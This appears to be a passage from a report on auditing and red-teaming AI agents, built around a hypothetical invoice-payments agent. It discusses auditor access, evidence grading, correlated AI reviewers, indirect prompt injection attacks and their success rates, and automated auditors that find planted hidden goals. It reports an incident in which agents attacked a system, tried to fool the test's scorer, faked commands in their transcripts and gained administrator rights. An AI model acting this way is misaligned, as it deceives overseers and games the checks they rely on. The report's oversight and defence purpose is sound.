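Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are unreliable for finding unusual failures, because the auditor has to guess which inputs matter. Black-box access also hides a system's parts. When an agent turns down a harmful request, the auditor can't tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked it, so can't predict what would happen if somebody switched the filter off. A developer who knows the test questions can make the problem worse by correcting only those answers and not the underlying fault.

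Developers worry that an outside auditor with the weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets the auditor run any procedure on the weights without being able to copy them. The auditor could then run all the white-box tests in the table, so the risk of a leak is a weak reason to refuse those tests altogether. The auditor would still need documents and source code for the outside-the-box checks.

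When Casper and colleagues wrote, developers had mostly given outside auditors black-box access and a few documents. Some have since provided more. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the raw text of those models' reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each developer as a whole instead of a single model. That is a sensible way to study dangers inside the company, but it doesn't show how a customer's agent will behave with the customer's tools.

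### What an auditor of an agent also needs

Full access to a model leaves much of an agent out of view. For the payments agent, the auditor would also need these:

| What the auditor needs | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Harness code | Testing the spending-limit check and the monitor separately from the model |
| Tool definitions, which tell the model what each tool does | Listing every action the agent could take, including those it never took in a test |
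| Permissions | Working out the worst the agent could do, whatever the model decides |
| Full transcripts | Finding runs that reached the right result in the wrong way |
| A resettable test environment | Repeating a run from the same starting point to measure consistency |

Some of these tests have a rough black-box substitute. The auditor can find the spending limit without reading any code by submitting invoices for $9,999 and $10,001. But if the check ignored payments in yen, the auditor would discover this only if they happened to try yen, whereas a programmer could see it in the code within minutes. In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. The claim is partly right for the payments agent, because the harness code reveals little about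 which invoices the model will accept as genuine, but reading the code is clearly the better way to check the spending limit.

The items in the table also belong to different parties. The developer has the harness code, the customer sets the permissions, and the bank keeps the record of payments. Even with broad access from the developer, an auditor may therefore be unable to test the agent that the customer uses.

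Access to a finished product can help auditors even without the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received early access to ChatGPT Agent, so its testers could study how the system's parts worked together before they tried to break into the released version.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

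After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the process in enough detail to serve as a worked example of an audit. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, rather than the single two-day visit originally planned.

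| What they received | What they couldn't do or confirm |
|---|---|
| A copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files | Rule out that agents had edited entries before OpenAI made the copy |
| About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning | Recover missing parts, or confirm independently that OpenAI had removed nothing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters off, to help with the analysis | Run the research model behind most of the attack |
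| Further data on request | Search OpenAI's systems directly |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Assess OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, which were out of scope |

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI's account is that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. The difference matters for designing the next test, because removing the answers from the internet wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

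The extra visits changed what the researchers could conclude. On the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Those transcripts came mostly from attackers, so the researchers couldn't use them to estimate how many agents on the message board stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search for use of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. If auditors accept a developer's first selection, their results may reflect how the transcripts were chosen rather than how the agents generally behave.

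To check for gaps in its transcripts, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if METR had traced all 100 messages, by the rule of three about 3% of the relevant messages, or some 2,000, could still have come from agents outside the set.

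Time and computing power limited the work as much as secrecy did. Suppose the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, which fits METR's description of many of them. One person would need about 180 years of full-time work to read them all. An AI model could read them far faster, but OpenAI at first limited the researchers to 40 million tokens a minute, so one complete reading would take 2.7 hours. It later raised the limit to 400 million, which would cut the time to 16 minutes. This matters when researchers have two days and every new question may require another reading.

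METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the computing for free. Few auditors could pay that much themselves, and an auditor that relies on free credits depends on the developer for its tools even if it takes no fee.

Access to raw reasoning was also important because ordinary customers often see only a summary, which can leave out the sentence where an agent recognises that it is breaking a rule. METR's researchers could read the original text, but OpenAI let them quote only 30 passages from it in public. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100, so they had to paraphrase some of their evidence for the public, and readers can't check those paraphrases against the originals.

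The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked METR to add. It left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR had earlier proposed fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. It expected each to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

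METR's researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside auditors, and they acknowledged that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. Any invited auditor faces the same pressure. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how a team with guaranteed future access would have written the same report.

### Using AI to review the transcripts

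The three researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and summarise the findings. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only part of it. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents.

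Some of the mistakes were large. One agent left out a lot of data from an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third agent was reviewing an attack in which an agent used stolen credentials to propose harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another agent to check, it suggested that the first review might have been too severe, because the other attackers had approved the plan.

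The number of agents counted as misbehaving depends on the instructions given to the reviewing model. Using a narrow definition, METR found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, and found a share of around 50%. Auditors should publish their criteria with any such percentage.

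GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. Even an honest reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it is reviewing. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula to show how much this can matter. If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

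probability that both miss it = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 20% of the payments agent's faults. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of the faults get past both reviewers. That share rises to 12% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if the correlation is 1, because the second reviewer then catches nothing the first missed.

Each additional copy of the same model helps less than the last. In a related formula, n reviewers with correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, so switching to another company's model may not be enough. For the payments agent, the auditor could use ordinary code to compare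 every payment with the list of confirmed accounts, and ask a person to read a random sample of transcripts.

### Evidence from the system under audit

An auditor usually has to rely on records that the audited agent or its developer produced. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear cases of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful fake would be harder to find. The agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the messages, because every attempt it saw had failed.

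Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have changed it without anyone noticing:

| Grade | Evidence | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent reports that it checked the bank account |
| 1 | Logs that the agent can't change but the provider can | The developer's record of tool calls |
| 2 | Records that nobody can alter secretly after they are made | Logs with a digital fingerprint lodged with an outside witness |
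| 3 | Records that nobody could have faked when making them | Logs from protected hardware that certifies which program ran |

They use a similar 0-to-3 scale for the auditor's independence from the audited organisation and for how few technical components the two share. The lowest of the three scores becomes the overall grade. METR's evidence would score no higher than 1, because OpenAI controlled the logs. White-box access wouldn't raise that score, because an auditor with complete access may still be reading records that someone has changed.

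Taking the lowest score prevents a famous auditor's name from making up for weak evidence. It also loses information, since METR's investigation could get the same grade as one by OpenAI's own staff using the same logs. Publishing all three scores would be more useful. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a second AI agent and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a model with values they chose, so it illustrates how shared weaknesses add up but doesn't measure any real audit.

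A record can be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring program that stopped reading each web page after 8,388,608 bytes. It recorded exactly that amount for 74 addresses, so those records may have covered only the beginning of each page. A digital signature would have shown that nobody had changed the records, but not whether anything was missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what group it came from and what the collector left out. If the payments agent's log stops at step 15, an auditor can't use it to show that the agent sent no money at step 18.

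### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Most of these limits exist because auditors visit briefly and at the developer's invitation. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company for longer and with access closer to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed.

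On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluators will be able to watch models during training and speak to employees. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

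The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. They wrote that AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture for an evaluation. The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it makes money by helping companies adopt AI. Even if payment doesn't depend on the findings, an evaluator can lose its independence if it knows that the developer might not hire it again after a critical report.

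METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people understand these systems well enough to audit them, and many have worked together, so excluding everyone with a personal connection could leave no qualified auditors.

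Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members use company computers and have nearly the same access to tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting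 than to auditing, although it will publish some of its findings.

Critics argue that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

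Access to staff had already caused a dispute. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account and says it remains committed to working with external assessors. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Staff often know which tests the company abandoned or which warnings managers ignored, and auditors will learn less if staff think that mentioning these things could end their careers.

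### Who controls what they publish

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

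Developers have good reason to be cautious. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, and some details could help criminals. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reuters' sources described possible precautions, such as having company staff watch the evaluators or barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies, and employees may speak less freely with a colleague watching.

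Redaction is difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. METR's November report on Anthropic found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could help others speed up.

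Apollo's terms with OpenAI offer a partial solution. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects Apollo from publishing a rumour, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account private whenever no document supports it.

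### What the law requires

External evaluators have access at Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement, and the companies choose whom to invite. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. These concern a developer's safety controls and wouldn't require anyone to test the payments agent with a particular customer's tools.

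The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them, and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. The Act doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but those that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to external evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

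The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but paying invoices isn't one of those uses. A company could therefore build its payments agent on a model that has passed every required evaluation and still have no legal duty to let an outsider test the agent itself.

Laws can require audits of systems already in use. Casper and colleagues cite New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated tools that help employers make hiring decisions. Two California bills from 2025 were broader. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help customers find an auditor, but it wouldn't give that auditor a right to see the harness.

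Even when no law requires an audit, a court hearing a lawsuit can order a company to produce documents that it would never give a voluntary assessor, but only after the harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face breach among 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### What an audit report should disclose

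When access varies this much, readers need to know what the auditor had. *Audit Cards* proposes that every report cover six subjects, and its review of existing reports found that most left out important ones, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and their level of access. For the payments agent, a card might look like this:

| Subject | What the report would disclose |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Names, relevant experience, who paid, and other business with the developer or customer |
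| Scope | One configuration, paying invoices from existing suppliers; no refunds |
| Method | 300 invoices with altered accounts, five runs each, marked against the bank's records |
| Access | Harness code, permissions and raw reasoning for ten days; no weights |
| Integrity of the process | Who selected the transcripts, what the developer removed, and whether it saw the tests beforehand |
| Review | Who checked the findings, and how somebody can challenge them |

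An agent audit should also report the exact tool definitions and permissions, the share of transcripts with missing parts, and which AI models helped review them. METR's report on the breach includes much of this. It also opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement reveals none of the developer's secrets, and its absence from a heavily redacted report would be a warning sign.

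## What can red-teaming an agent establish?

Testing the payments agent on three hundred invoices with altered bank accounts shows how it handles forgeries written in advance. A real thief whose first invoice fails can write a better one and try again. Red-teamers imitate the thief, using the agent's response to each attempt to plan the next. Getting the agent to pay proves that the failure is possible, but if they never succeed, an auditor needs to know a lot about their search for a working attack before concluding anything.

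### An exercise on the payments agent

The team starts by stating the harmful outcome precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened. For the payments agent, this outcome might be that the test bank receives a request to pay an account that no employee has confirmed. The team can check this against the bank's own record.

The team then decides what the imagined attacker can see and do, because the same success means different things for different attackers.

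| Attacker | Access | What a success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Sends emails and invoices, and sees only whether money arrives | Anyone with the company's email address could steal from it |
| Dishonest supplier | Also has a genuine supplier record and a history of messages | The company has to trust every supplier it pays |
| Insider | Also reads the instructions of the agent and the monitor | The controls fail once somebody knows how they work |

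A stranger can attack in two ways. An ordinary forgery gives the agent false facts, such as a new account number for Harlow Print. An *indirect prompt injection* hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as an email, file or web page. This can work because the harness puts the developer's instructions and the supplier's email in one input to the model, and the model doesn't reliably tell them apart.

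During the search, the team develops its attacks on some of the invoices and holds back the rest to check whether an attack also works on invoices it wasn't tuned on. The team logs every attempt, including the failures, so that others can judge how thorough the search was.

An attack that works once may have succeeded by chance. Suppose the team tries 400 different invoices, and each has a 1% chance of fooling the agent. About four will succeed, although none is much of a threat alone. The team resets the test environment and runs each successful attack again, perhaps 20 times, leaving the original success out of the count. If an attack works in 7 of the 20 reruns, its success rate is probably between 15% and 59%. If it never works again, the team should still report it, because a real attacker could also succeed by chance.

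The report to the developer describes the outcome, the access, the number of attempts, the time spent and how often each attack worked when repeated. It includes the working attacks, but a public version should leave them out. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. It also criticises red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system and people around it. A team that took this advice would also test the payments agent by phoning an employee to try to get a false account confirmed.

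### New attacks and repeated attempts

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how much red-teaming results depend on the attacks used. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. In each test, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters planted text with instructions for a harmful one. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024.

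The strongest published attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on a random part of the office tasks and tried them on the rest. The best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they were not designed for. The model is now two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But both measurements used the same model, and an auditor using only the published attacks would have reported about a seventh of the success rate that a determined attacker could reach.

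CAISI also tried each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when an attack only had to work once in 25 attempts. If every attack had had the same 57% chance, practically all of them would have worked at least once, so the failure of about a fifth of them every time must have been due to more than chance. Repeated attempts can therefore help an auditor distinguish attacks the agent resists consistently from those it resists only by chance.

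The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and the average doesn't show how much results differed between them. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could let an attacker take over the user's computer. A report on the payments agent should likewise list attacks that only get a reply separately from those that get money.

### Two public competitions

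Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run much larger searches by paying members of the public to attack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a challenge that UK AISI and several developers sponsored in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges assessed the attacks first, and experts from the government institutes decided appeals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition, also hosted by Gray Swan, that dealt only with indirect injection. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

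| | 2025 challenge | Competition published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | 3.2 |

Participants broke every model in both competitions. The later competition used different models and stricter rules, so the similar figures in the last row don't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. In most of that competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. An agent that paid a thief and then reported a routine payment to Harlow Print would have met both conditions.

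*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives a success rate of 12.7%, but that is a share of user sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests to the agent in 5.7%. The higher rate for indirect injections is a concern for a payments agent, because it has to read emails from strangers, and those emails can contain injections.

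In the 2025 challenge, attacks often transferred from one model to another. Attacks that beat the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A thief could therefore develop an attack on a model that is cheap to query and then try it on the payments agent.

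Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 44 had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition. Their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Auditors who reuse attacks from earlier work should therefore check which models those attacks were written for, because a collection that beat only weak models can make a stronger one look invulnerable.

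Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked for the developers' extra filters to be off. But the rates understate the danger in one respect, because they average over beginners and experts, and over early failures and finished attacks. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% rate therefore reflects how rarely participants found an attack that worked on Opus 4.5, and an attacker who already has one can expect to succeed far more often.

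### AI systems as auditors

Competition entrants search for harms the organisers have specified. An auditor may also want to know whether a model has a harmful tendency that nobody has thought to look for. Several groups have built AI agents for this open-ended work. To measure how well these agents perform, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model and see whether the agent finds it.

Anthropic built three such agents in 2025 and used them in its assessment of Claude 4:

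- The *investigator* tried to uncover a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret. It had tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. A single investigator succeeded in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to get stuck on an early theory. When many ran in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.
- The *evaluation agent* received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it.
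- The *red-teaming agent* held hundreds of conversations with a model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read through many transcripts that it had flagged as possibly concerning.

The 42% may be too high for a new case, because Anthropic had also used that hidden-goal model while developing the investigator. The 88% comes from a much easier task than the other two figures, since somebody had already told the agent what to test for.

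Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) made this approach available to outsiders as free software. One model acts as the auditor, inventing situations for the target model and writing the replies of simulated tools. Another model scores the transcript. In its first trial, Petri ran 111 starting instructions on 14 models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic test of automated auditors so far in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They trained in each behaviour by two methods, one using 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving this way and the other using conversations in which it did so. They then trained each model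 to deny the behaviour, again by two methods, which made 56 models in all. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped a little on the easiest models and made results worse on those with the stronger training in denial. Auditors may need access to a model's weights for other reasons, but in these tests that access didn't make up for a poor search.

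The training method affected the results as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An auditing agent therefore has no single detection rate that an auditor could quote for a new model.

Two other papers address weaknesses in these auditors. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditing agents often refuse to play a user who wants to cause a catastrophe, or fail to get harmful results from the target, which makes the target look safer than it is. Its own auditor does play such a user. To avoid the artificial look of invented situations, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit with the record of a real coding session, which the auditing model then continues for several turns.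 An auditor of the payments agent could do the same with a real exchange between a supplier and the accounts department.

People can also use AI to help with only part of the search. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people test shopping assistants with and without AI help. With help, their average attack success rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks. But the AI's suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next. Participants also often accepted its verdicts and draft reports with few changes, so if the AI overlooked a harmful reply, the person using it may well have too.

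### Planted flaws and natural ones

Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in a way researchers can readily interpret. A flaw that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training could be spread more widely. How a flaw is planted can also leave traces that a particular tool is well suited to detect. The plain-text tool did best on models trained with documents, reaching 86.6% in one group. That result may depend as much on the documents as on the flaw.

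Researchers can also plant only flaws they have thought of. Their auditing agent can rely on there being something to find, whereas a real model may have no serious flaw or a dozen. A real model also comes with no answer key for checking the agent's ten guesses, so the auditor has to investigate each one.

Some natural flaws could be easier to find, though. The planted models were trained to deny their flaws, and a model that developed a flaw by accident may not hide it. Anthropic's agents did find real behaviours in Claude Opus 4 that the company then described in its published assessment. Results on planted flaws are therefore useful for comparing auditing tools, but they could overestimate or underestimate how many natural flaws an audit will catch. The models in *AuditBench* were also chatbots without access to a bank account or a mailbox, so the results apply even less to the payments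 agent.

### What does a failed search show?

One confirmed attack disproves a claim that the agent never pays unconfirmed accounts, even if the input was unusual or 10,000 other inputs failed. But the auditor has to check that the attack works in the configuration the customer uses, with its filters on and with no more access than a thief could get.

A red team that finds no failures hasn't measured the agent's failure rate. The bound from a series of clean runs assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the real ones, but red-teamers choose their inputs. If all 10,000 of a red team's forged invoices fail to fool the agent, that doesn't show that fewer than 3 in 10,000 future forgeries would succeed, because a real thief won't draw at random from the red team's list. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to their target easily beat defences with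 a reported attack success rate of zero.

A measured success rate applies only to the attacker that was tested. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a test of agent security, ran a standard attacking agent 50 times in each of 21 scenarios, and in three scenarios it never succeeded. If the runs were independent, that agent's chance of success in each of those three is probably below 6%. An attacker with a different approach might still succeed on the first attempt.

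Defenders of red-teaming can reply that this is too strict, because people often rely on failed searches. For instance, people trust a safe more after a locksmith has spent a day failing to open it. If the searchers were skilled, caught known flaws and had stopped finding new ones, their failure should count as some evidence. Each of these three conditions strengthens that evidence, but each also has a weakness.

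**Effort.** Almost 2,000 people attacking for a month broke all 22 models in the 2025 challenge. An agent that survived a comparable search would very probably be harder to break than those were. But hours and attempts are a crude measure of effort. Dziemian and colleagues found groups of nearly identical texts among the successful attacks in the later competition, and these worked across several scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the other 463 participants might have missed the template. Park and colleagues' results also suggest that the same people can search much more or less effectively depending on their tools.

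**Known flaws.** An auditor can plant weaknesses in a copy of the payments agent, without telling the red team what they are, and see how many it finds. If a serious flaw exists with probability p before the search, and the team would find it with probability d, then after a search that finds nothing

probability that the flaw exists = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 20%. If the detection rate is 51.3%, the average for *AuditBench*'s easiest models, a failed search lowers the probability to 11%. If the rate is 22.2%, the average for the hardest, the probability falls only to 16%. The auditor has to guess both p and the detection rate for natural flaws. That rate can be very low for some kinds of flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which people who could only send inputs and read replies failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

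**Falling discovery rates.** Suppose the red team has 60 successful attacks of 17 kinds, and three of those kinds have appeared only once. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next success will be of a new kind at about 3 in 60, or 5%. This assumes that the same people keep searching in the same way. A newcomer with other ideas might find three new kinds in a week. The method also requires some successes. If the team has never got the agent to pay a thief, it has no discovery rate to track, although it could count near misses, such as payment requests that only the monitor stopped.

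In the competition published in 2026, the number of successful attacks on every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. For several models it rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had discovered an effective strategy and were reusing it. Projecting the trend from the first 4,000 attempts would have underestimated how vulnerable those models were. The totals count every successful attack, including variations on earlier ones, so they don't show whether participants kept finding new kinds of attack.

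The auditor can still defend a limited conclusion. If four experienced people with the harness code spent 200 hours on the payments agent, found nine of ten planted weaknesses, and never got it to pay an unconfirmed account, then a less skilled thief with less time and less access would probably fail too. The company learns something about ordinary thieves from this, but very little about an unusually inventive one or an attack published next year. The auditor also can't use the result to estimate how many thefts to expect per million invoices.

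### From findings to repeatable tests

A finding is more useful if others can reproduce it. The team saves the attack with the agent's configuration, the starting contents of the mailbox and database, and the rule for deciding whether the attack worked, so the developer can rerun it on every new version. Park and colleagues interviewed four people who work on responsible AI in industry. The interviewees wanted to know whether a successful attack still worked after a fix, what the audit had covered, and how well the auditing agents performed.

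Large searches have produced public tests in this way. CAISI released its additions to AgentDojo publicly, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* lets anyone run the test with a few commands. The 2025 challenge produced a set of 4,700 attacks, which its organisers tried on 19 models. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when they faced one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios when they faced 10 to 100.

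A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once developers can train on it. A model can learn to reject those 4,700 texts, or texts that resemble them, and remain vulnerable to others. Its score then improves much more than its safety. This can happen even if developers don't intend to cheat, because they have a legitimate use for the attacks. The organisers of the later competition gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models so that it could strengthen those models.

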